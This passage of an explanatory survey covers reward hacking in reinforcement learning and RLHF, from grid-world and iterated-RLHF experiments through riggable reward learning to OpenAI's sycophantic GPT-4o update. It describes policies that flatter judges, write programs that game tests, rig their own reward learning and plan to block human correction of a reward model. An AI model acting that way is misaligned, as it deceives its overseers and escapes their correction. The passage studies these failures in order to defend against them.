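Much of this success may have come from the clean data. As a control, the team froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from everything, without blocking. In five of the seven tasks, this agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. Agents in the Atari experiments exploited frozen reward models, but most of the hacks here relied on bonuses that were absent from the early data, so a reward model fitted to those data would assign them little reward.

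The best evidence for blocking comes from a grid world in which the agent loses reward for taking a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present. True performance fell sharply with the frozen reward model, while the agent trained with blocking continued to avoid the shortcut. Blocking became less reliable when the team increased the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten, although this changed only how the grid looked. In the tomato task, blocking worked only with a simulation that tracked which tomatoes had really been watered.

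Opryshko and colleagues proved that if the system estimates both copies' true returns to within ε, it rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. If the estimates are accurate to within 5 points, for example, the system could still accept an experience that lowers the true return by up to 10 points. The designers would not normally know ε, because it depends on the true reward.

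The method can't correct an error that was in the reward from the beginning. In the team's CoastRunners example, if the reward model has already learned that hitting targets is worth points, the copy that circles in the lagoon gets the higher score and the system blocks nothing. Preference-Based Reward Repair could in principle fix this, because a judge who compared circling with an ordinary race would prefer the race. But this fix depends on honest comparisons, and a method that refits its reward to every new judgment is more vulnerable if the agent can influence the feedback.

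## Experiments that retrain the reward models of language models

Developers of language models usually correct a reward model in rounds. This procedure, iterated RLHF, repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes pairs of replies to a set of prompts.
2. People choose the better reply in each pair.
3. Engineers train a new reward model on these choices, usually together with choices from earlier rounds.
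4. They train a policy on the new reward model, and that policy writes the replies for the next round.

Reward models are retrained in extra rounds because they are least accurate when comparing the high-scoring replies that training produces. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested a reward model on pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold. Its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three causes: good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and their scores are close together. Collecting new comparisons directly addresses only the shortage of data.

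The team at the AI company Anthropic also split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one of those models to train a policy. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model. This test can't reveal errors that both models share.

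### Weekly updates at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic then trained new reward models and policies about once a week for five weeks. RLHF tends to make a policy's replies less varied, so the team had several versions of the policy talk to the crowdworkers at once. Even with fresh data, the final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices less accurately when the replies were better. It predicted 74% of choices between replies from the early models, 70% when a reward model had picked the best of several replies, and 67% when the replies came from the updated policies.

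To check that the gains didn't come just from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only replies from the early models and the other using an equal mix of early replies, best-of-several replies and replies from the updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that the choice of replies to judge matters, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weekly rounds from that of best-of-several selection. The team also thinks its crowdworkers probably improved during the project.

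More rounds don't help with faults that the judges overlook. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links, and comparing newer replies would presumably have reinforced that preference. The instructions caused another problem. When crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, they had to pick the more harmful of two, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply to a difficult request looks like. Many early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The weekly updates covered only helpfulness, so they did not test whether new comparisons would fix this.

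Meta followed a similar schedule for its Llama 2 chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) describes weekly batches of comparisons, about 1.4 million in all, and five successive RLHF versions. Meta's own reward models scored the chat model above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. With GPT-4 as the judge, the margin was smaller, but the last version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human evaluators, using a different set of prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of comparisons, preferred ChatGPT nearly as often, and called the other 31.5% ties.

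The Meta team looked for overoptimisation by scoring replies with a second reward model, trained on public data, and saw no divergence between the two models' scores. The team suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason, but couldn't confirm this without a version trained in a single round. The third version of the language model, which learned only from the best replies of the second, became worse at writing rhymes. Training later versions on the best replies from all earlier rounds fixed this.

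### Which errors retraining should remove

Gao and colleagues had used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict what k rounds would achieve. They assumed that a policy covers a total distance d (again the square root of the KL divergence) in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, and that the coefficients a and b stay the same:

R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

This equals k times the gain from a single round of length d/k. Each round starts again on the steep early part of the curve and ends before much of the decline. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and a total distance of 20, again chosen for illustration:

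| Rounds | Distance per round | Gain per round | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 15.4 |

Doubling the number of rounds adds about 3.5, so each additional round adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short enough.

Retraining affects only the b term, which mainly reflects distribution shift. Suppose that longer replies were always better in the original data, so the reward model learned to reward length without limit. The policy's replies then become too long, people compare some of them, and the next reward model can learn at what point extra length stops making a reply better.

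Random noise in the scores is part of the a term, which does not change with the number of rounds. In the simplest case, if noise makes up a quarter of the variance in proxy scores, about a quarter of any rise in the proxy score is illusory. Switching to a new reward model with as much noise does not reduce this error.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Gao and colleagues left the multi-round experiment to others. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, carried it out with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. Each of the four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, followed by 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a very small KL penalty. The team usually ran each method eight times and varied three choices:

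| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | The latest round's, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them |
| Reward for the policy | The latest reward model, the mean or lowest score of all models so far, or one model with their averaged parameters |
| Starting point for the policy | The original model, the previous round's policy, or a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies |

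In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model stayed above zero beyond that point, whichever way the team had combined the data. They scored highest when trained with all the comparisons.

Part of that advantage comes from the amount of data, since a reward model trained on all the comparisons has four times as many by the last round. Using newer comparisons also helped, as training on only the latest ones gave much better results than the first round with no more data. But 1,000 comparisons is very few, and Gao and colleagues' proxies needed more than that to do much better than guessing. Keeping old data could therefore help a developer who starts with tens of thousands of comparisons less.

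Combining the reward models helped less than keeping all the data. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or their parameters worked about as well as using the latest model alone. With the larger models, using the mean or lowest score came close to keeping all the data.

The results depended heavily on the policy each round started from. Restarting from the original model was most reliable, although it discards the previous round's progress. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from overoptimisation. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, since a policy that always writes nearly the same thing leaves reinforcement learning little to select from. Blending the policies led to steady improvement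 on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

These results partly fit Gao and colleagues' prediction, since gains shrank from round to round and, for most methods, had largely levelled off after three. But the formula describes a policy that carries on from each round to the next, and that version did worst. This is probably because each round in the formula stops early, while these policies trained for the full 6,000 steps in every round. With the illustrative numbers above, a single round that covers a distance of more than 55 ends with a lower gold score than it started with, and repeating it would lower the score further.

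Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every setup the team tried. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together, but the mismatch between their full distributions grew again in every round as the policy moved far from its starting point. Existing theory does not guarantee that retraining will eventually converge either. A theorem about repeated retraining would guarantee this if small changes to the reward model caused only small changes in the policy's replies, but reinforcement learning can turn a small change in reward into a large change in behaviour.

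All of these models are tiny by current standards. The gold model also stayed fixed, whereas people's judgments vary and a capable enough policy might influence them.

### Updating after every batch

Developers can also update reward models much more often. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared four schedules for a 9-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated people's choices.

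- Offline: collect every choice on the original model's replies, then train once.
- Periodic: train a new reward model and a new policy after every 25,600 choices.
- Online: adjust both models after every 64 choices.
- Directed: do the same, but ask about the two replies, out of 16, on which 100 small reward networks disagree most.

All three alternatives beat offline training, and the directed method did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched offline training on 200,000. The team projects that a million choices would match offline training on a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

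Constant updating can be unstable. With earlier online methods, performance collapsed after some number of batches. The training signal is the predicted chance that a reply beats its rival, minus one half, so a reply with a 60% chance of winning gets 0.1 and its rival gets −0.1. The team added a small positive constant to every signal, which prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

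As in the gold-model experiments, the same simulator supplied the choices and scored the results, so a policy that exploited a flaw in the simulator would have scored well.

A fixed reward model becomes unreliable sooner on some tasks than on others. In *CoRe* (2026), after only a few hundred updates, a video generator reached a region where its fixed reward model scored everything highly, regardless of quality. The paper addresses this by updating the reward model along with the generator. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), by contrast, a frozen model used to judge answers to problems remained about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones throughout 310 training steps. Even there, performance later declined in runs that used the model's continuous scores as the reward, as the policy exploited a remaining length bias.

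### Training one model to find the exploits

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) search for exploits deliberately rather than waiting for a policy to find them. They train a language model called the Hacker to write replies that a frozen reward model overrates. A second network, the Auditor, learns to distinguish these replies from good ones using the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also loses reward when the Auditor detects its replies, so it has to keep finding new exploits.

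The team then freezes the Auditor and trains an ordinary policy on a discounted reward:

discounted reward = reward × A^γ

A is the Auditor's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a reply is genuinely good, and γ sets the severity of the discount. In a test with 500 good replies and 500 exploits, all with high reward, the reward model scored the two groups almost identically, but A averaged 0.89 for the good replies and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ = 2, a reply with A = 0.89 would keep 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 would keep 4%.

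The main results for one of the three models tested, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, were:

| Measure | Before RLHF | Reward model alone | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Length of summaries (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
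| Programs that pass held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The retrained reward model was also trained on the Hacker's replies, so comparing it with the Auditor is fair. Retraining removed much of the hacking, but the Auditor removed more and reduced helpfulness less. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining being a one-time fix that a policy can get around. But they also froze the Auditor during the final training, so its advantage more likely comes from its access to activations and its long training against the Hacker.

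The Auditor may miss exploits unlike those it was trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padded replies fairly well, and vice versa. But one trained on either of these was only slightly better than guessing at detecting cheating on programming tests, and the same was true in reverse. The method also relies on human-preferred replies, checked against a separate measure for each task, as its examples of good behaviour. If those preferences are mistaken, the Auditor could learn to approve the mistake.

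### Penalties and rubrics that change during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores with written penalties. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's replies, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes a penalty for at most one of them. A smaller model checks every later reply against the list of penalties, and each one that applies lowers the reward by 0.5 points. The method removes penalties that no longer apply to any reply.

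The team tried this on a 35-billion-parameter model in two tasks, scoring the results on outside benchmarks:

| Task | Reward model alone: peak, then end | With penalties: peak, then end |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical counselling | 3.69, then 3.39 | 3.92, then 3.84 |
| Creative writing | 58.9, then 56.0 | 62.1, then 60.8 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither pattern would matter in a single reply, which helps explain why a reward model that scores replies one at a time did not detect the problem. The same language model wrote the counselling penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but the method also scored well ahead under a different grader.

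Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs illustrating the discovered habits to its original 30,000 and retrained it. Its test accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. However, they tried only one round of retraining and collected no new human judgments for it. They also required the preferred reply in each added pair to score highly under the old reward model, so the new model may have inherited some of the old one's errors.

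Many developers now replace the reward model with a language model that grades replies against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. Policies can exploit fixed rubrics too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took the criteria that the grader judged a policy to have newly satisfied and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. During training on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. A typical grading error was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

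Even when the policy was trained with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred it to the original model, but judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the rubrics rewarded answers for including things, so Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to make more claims. A perfect grader would have rewarded this too, because the problem was what the rubric left out.

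Several methods therefore change the rubric during training. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the DR Tulu system adds rules against exploits as they appear, and *MetaRubric* (2026) adapts its criteria to the policy's replies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead removes a random part of the rubric at each step, which makes it harder for a policy to rely on one template. This doesn't require anyone to spot the exploit, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

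Some researchers also update the reward model without new outside judgments. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) does this with the policy's replies and the reward model's own scores for them. One of the paper's simpler baselines trains the reward model to prefer the reply it scored highest to the one it scored lowest. If the reward model already overrates long replies, this training would tend to strengthen the error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns more generally that a policy and a reward model that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on the same shortcuts.

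## Analyses of agents that influence the reward they are trained on

When people keep retraining a reward model on new behaviour, the policy helps produce the data that shapes its next reward. A simple case is the robot hand that won its evaluators' approval by only appearing to grasp an object. The policy learned to do this by trial and error, but a more capable agent might foresee how its actions would change its reward and choose them for that reason.

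*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward while maximising it. One example is an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password. Because it indirectly earns reward when the user enters the right password, it has an incentive to tell the user what the password is.

### A child choosing a career

Their main example is a child deciding between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent recommends. Banking is easier to succeed in, so a child with the banker reward earns 10 points and a child with the doctor reward earns 1.

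Whether the child learns anything by asking depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | What the child can change by choosing whom to ask | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Both say banker or both say doctor, with equal probability | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each independently says banker or doctor, with equal probability | The answer, but not its odds | Influenceable but unriggable |
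| The mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor | The answer and its odds | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change which reward it should expect to end up with. In symbols, the process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy π, from any point onward:

Σ P(h | π) · P(R | h) · R

The sum runs over all histories h and candidate rewards R, and P(R | h) is the probability that the process settles on R after history h. When the parents answer independently, the average is half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward, whichever parent the child asks. When their answers are certain to differ, the average is the banker reward if the child asks the mother and the doctor reward if the child asks the father.

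A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world fix the right reward and the agent's experience only provides evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Here μ is a possible world. Independent parents fail this test because the world alone doesn't determine which career the child concludes is right. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, and a child who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is.

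Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong's later paper, *Learning and manipulating learning*, links unriggability to a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Someone who runs a fair test can't predict which way the result will move their beliefs, because if they could, they would have changed their beliefs already, so a child who knows that the mother will say banker isn't testing anything by asking her.

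An unriggable process can still lead an agent to behave badly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and plays to lose.

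### Choosing what every candidate reward ranks lower

Riggable processes can produce stranger behaviour. Suppose the mother is certain to say banker, the father is certain to say doctor, and asking the mother costs 1 point whichever career turns out to be right:

| | Banker reward | Doctor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father earns one more point than asking the mother under both candidate rewards. But an agent that maximises whatever reward it ends up with asks the mother, because that leads to 9 points as a banker, while asking the father leads to 1 point as a doctor. It gives up the extra point to get the reward that is easier to earn.

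Armstrong and colleagues proved that an optimal agent in an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every candidate reward. They also proved that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the rewards would lead an optimal agent to make such a choice. One such relabelling subtracts a point from both rewards when the agent asks the mother. A riggable process may therefore work well with one set of rewards and fail with another that has the same structure.

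The team also trained agents in a small grid world. From the start, money is one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, and the right career is the one the mother would recommend. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward is an equal mix of the banker and doctor rewards.

| Parents' answers | What the agent learned to do | Return by its own reward | True return | True return of an uninfluenceable agent |
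|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, equal odds | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When the parents were certain to disagree, the agent asked the mother even though it could already predict her answer, because its reward would change only once it heard her. When both parents would say doctor, the agent avoided asking either of them, because the money was worth 5 points to it while it stayed uncertain and nothing once it had asked. Opryshko and colleagues deliberately built a similar resistance to learning into their system, to protect a good reward from false data.

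The grid-world results show what can follow from the definitions, but they do not measure how often real systems behave this way. The theory assumes an agent that knows how its actions will change its reward and plans accordingly. In ordinary iterated RLHF, the policy trains on one fixed reward model per round, so its replies are not rewarded in that round for their effect on the next reward model. The policy can still influence that model, but it has much less incentive to do so.

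### Putting the reward beyond the agent's control

Armstrong and colleagues describe a general way to make a learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If the instruction refers instead to what would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, writing a note doesn't change the reward the agent is told to maximise.

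In the grid world, the agent's reward became whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. When the agent already knew her answer, it went directly to the money or the stethoscope.

This is difficult because the agent must predict what people would have said in a situation that never happened. Designers also have to settle the learning process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. But being able to intervene is a large part of why designers want to keep updating a reward.

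The designers would also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that the agent couldn't satisfy the definitions in unintended ways. That brings back some of the difficulty of writing a reward by hand.

Settling for an unriggable process doesn't avoid these problems. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. But the rewards in that uninfluenceable process can be odd. If the parents' answers are independent, for example, a world in which both say banker would need a reward of 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. They leave open whether an "almost unriggable" process could be easier to specify and still let people make changes.

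### The policy as leader and the reward model as follower

A policy that ignores its effect on the reward model can also learn the wrong behavior. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by producing replies, and the reward model follows by fitting people's judgments of them.

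They worked out what a policy would maximise if it took the follower's response into account:

effective reward(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

The first term is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, which is the proxy reward that ordinary training uses. The second is the steering term, in which I(x, y) is the direction that training on judgments of this reply would move the reward model's parameters, and g is the direction that would most increase the average score of the policy's replies. The steering term is positive if training on those judgments would raise that average, and negative if it would lower it.

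A simplified example shows why leaving out this term matters. Suppose replies differ only in their length y, in hundreds of words. The true reward is 10 · exp(−0.3(y − 2)²), which peaks at 10 for 200 words. The reward model can only multiply the length by some number w. In place of a KL penalty, the policy pays a cost of 0.1y². A policy trained on the current reward model maximises wy − 0.1y², so it chooses y = 5w:

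| w | Reply length | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 words | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.4 | 200 words | 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 300 words | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 0.79 | About 400 words | 3.1 | 3.1 |

At 200 words, the policy's replies are the best length, but the reward model gives them 0.8 when the judges would give them 10. Retraining has to raise that score and can only do so by increasing w, which favors longer replies. If each update is small, the replies settle at about 400 words, where the score equals the true reward. By then the judges have made no mistakes and the reward model is accurate on the replies it is given, but the true reward has fallen by more than two-thirds.

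Retraining would eventually make the reward model give any length its true reward, so a policy that anticipated this would choose about 190 words, slightly below the best length because of the cost. Gauthier and colleagues proved that a more general version of the ordinary process, with the same kind of reward model, also ends beyond the best point.

They call it alignment collapse when a policy fails to reach the better outcome because it ignores its effect on the reward model. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining the reward model on the resulting replies reinforces those errors. They also describe a related pattern in which retraining corrects an error, but only after the policy has moved on to other replies that the reward model overrates.

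Foresight prevents collapse in the length example because the judges are right. The steering term favours any reply that will raise the reward model's future scores for the policy, whether or not the policy deserves them. If flattery could win over the judges, a policy with foresight would have more incentive to rig the reward model by flattering them. Gauthier and colleagues describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overrating it.

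### Correcting for the policy's influence

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding the steering term to the training objective, a method they call foresighted policy optimisation. The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large reward model, so they use a simpler one that considers only how training on a reply would change that reply's own score:

correction = −(score − true reward) × sensitivity

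Sensitivity measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. Suppose reply A has a score of 8 and a true reward of 5, while reply B has a score of 6 and a true reward of 7. If the sensitivity and the weight on the correction are both 1, A's total falls to 5 and B's rises to 7, so the policy prefers B. This version does not credit a reply for raising the scores of other replies, so it leaves out part of the incentive to rig.

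But the formula requires the true reward, and designers who had that could train on it directly. A second version, the lookahead correction, replaces the unknown error with an estimate based on the last two reward models. If retraining has just lowered a reply's score from 8 to 7, the method treats the reply as still overrated and penalises it further.

The team first used two toy problems to test the version that uses the true reward. In one, an action was a list of 50 numbers, and the best action set three of them to 2 and the rest to 0. The reward model was linear, so it could not represent a peak. Over 300 rounds, ordinary training pushed the other 47 numbers further and further from 0, and the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed high. With the correction, the policy ended close to the best action.

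The other problem had 10 numbers, used a small neural network as the reward model, and ran for 4,000 rounds. The ordinary policy approached the best action and then drifted away, while the corrected policy converged on it. The result held across five runs.

On this problem, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. Widening the network's two hidden layers from 32 units to 256 largely eliminated collapse without any correction. Keeping all earlier data also brought ordinary training close to the best action, and it had similarly helped in the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues. Keeping only the latest 500 examples did not reliably help.

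### Results with a language model

Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, for 500 rounds of one prompt each. In every round, the policy wrote eight short replies and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. A frozen copy of the original model played the part of the human judges. A different language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness:

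| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-preference correction against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| True-preference correction against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% is weak evidence of what designers could achieve because, unlike ordinary training, that method consulted the simulated judge when choosing among the eight replies. The lookahead result is the relevant one. Its estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time, but its advantage was small, and nearly half of the comparisons were ties. The team also trained each model with a single random seed, so another run might have produced different results.

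The result is harder to interpret because the simulated judge preferred replies to which the original Llama model assigned high probability, whether or not they were true. A correction based on the judge's preferences could therefore have improved truthfulness partly by keeping the policy close to the original model. The comparisons do not include that model. Some of the gain may also come from caution. The model trained with the true-preference correction avoided several false claims, but it also failed to name the United Arab Emirates when a question described the country and gave the word "United".

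The reward model in this experiment may have been unusually prone to collapse because the team trained only its final layer. The theory also assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution and a bowl-shaped loss around it. The team checked this assumption at 81 points during the toy neural-network run, and it failed at all of them. The simplified correction still had nearly the same direction as the full formula at most of those points.

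### Plans that nobody has judged

Retraining on new behaviour also assumes that people will see an exploit before it does serious harm. This is reasonable for an agent that learns by trial and error in a game, because a bad attempt does little harm and people can use it in the next comparison, but it is less reasonable for an agent that plans.

Suppose people's judgments are perfect but too expensive to collect at every step, so designers train a reward model on some of them while the agent learns. The agent predicts the results of its actions and scores those results with the reward model. It may then find an untried plan that the reward model greatly overrates. People haven't judged anything like this plan because nothing like it has happened before, so they can begin to correct the reward model only after the first failure.

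Value iteration, a planning method that Turner discusses in *Reward is not the optimization target*, can lead an agent to pursue a reward it has never received. The method estimates the value of every state, and a large reward raises the estimates for the states that lead to it. Suppose an agent can earn 10 points on its first step by doing its job, but the reward model mistakenly assigns 100 points to a state that the agent has never visited and could reach on its third step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the plan that leads there is worth 0.9² × 100, or 81 points, so the agent follows it on its first attempt.

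If the agent also understands how its training works, it can predict that people will correct the reward model once they see the result. That correction would lower the agent's score under the current reward model, so a plan that prevents it could score even higher. The child who avoids both parents in the grid world has the same incentive.

The argument depends on reward models having such errors, and experiments with image classifiers suggest that they might. When researchers searched for the image that a classifier rated most strongly as a Dalmatian, the result looked more like a Dalmatian than random noise would, but it was not a picture of a dog. The more possibilities a planner can consider, the more chances it has to find such an error. The outcome could be disastrous or only somewhat worse than people wanted, depending on how far the highest-scoring plans are from good ones.

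More capable reward models may generalise well enough to avoid the problem. But they would have to be reliable about everything the planner can represent, which is harder than handling small changes to familiar inputs. Ensembles of reward models and KL penalties could also reduce the risk, but they would have the same limits as in ordinary RLHF.

Designers could instead penalise unfamiliar outcomes. Novelty is easier to recognise than value, but the penalty would also discourage good innovations, and an agent might even try to stop the world from changing. Designers could also train the agent directly on the expensive judgments, which removes the reward model's errors but leaves far less feedback to learn from.

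Reddy and colleagues dealt with the timing more directly by having people judge simulated behaviour in advance. This works only if the simulation shows the plans the agent would actually follow and people can recognise what is wrong with them.

Turner distinguishes systems that plan using predicted reward from policies that reward has only shaped. Given this distinction, the argument is strongest for agents that use the reward model to choose their actions. A chatbot doesn't normally use its reward model while it writes, so it could exploit an untested error only if it had learned to predict what the reward model scores highly.

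*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that earlier systems usually came across exploits through random exploration, whereas recent language models often reason about how they are evaluated and deliberately take unwanted actions to score well. This makes it harder to argue that a model will exploit only what it has already stumbled on, but it doesn't establish that the first exploit will be irreversible. Developers can still retrain a model that cheats on a test, but retraining would come too late if the first exploit did lasting damage outside the test.

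## Evidence from deployed and production-trained language models

Flawed rewards have affected products that hundreds of millions of people use. Developers have no true reward to compare the learned one with, so they notice odd behaviour and work backwards to whatever encouraged it. OpenAI has published accounts of two such investigations. It has also worked with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, to study whether training leads models to pursue the reward itself.

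### How a ChatGPT update became flattering

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

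OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | Primary signal | User feedback | Total with 20% weight on feedback | Total with 40% weight on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank reply | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering reply | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The primary signal always scores the frank reply higher, but once user feedback makes up more than a third of the total reward, training favours the flattering one. Someone who inspected each signal separately could find both reasonable and not foresee this.

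The explanation is tentative. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's account doesn't compare versions trained with and without the new signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, because people can press thumbs-up long before they find out whether the advice was good.

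### Why OpenAI's checks missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, including those for behaviour, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

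The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, among other measures, and the company had just added the same signal to the reward. A policy that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both the test and the reward. The testers, by contrast, were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI's guidelines describe.

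The company watched early use for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the old model back within about five days of the first release, which was possible only because there was an earlier version to restore. The rollback did not fix the reward, which required separate work.

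Most of the changes OpenAI announced were to how it checks models. It would test for sycophancy before each release, let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to weigh long-term user satisfaction more heavily in the feedback it collects. That is probably a better proxy than a quick click, though people can be satisfied for years with advice that serves them badly.

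### Where the goblins came from

A sillier fault, ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", took much longer to trace. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

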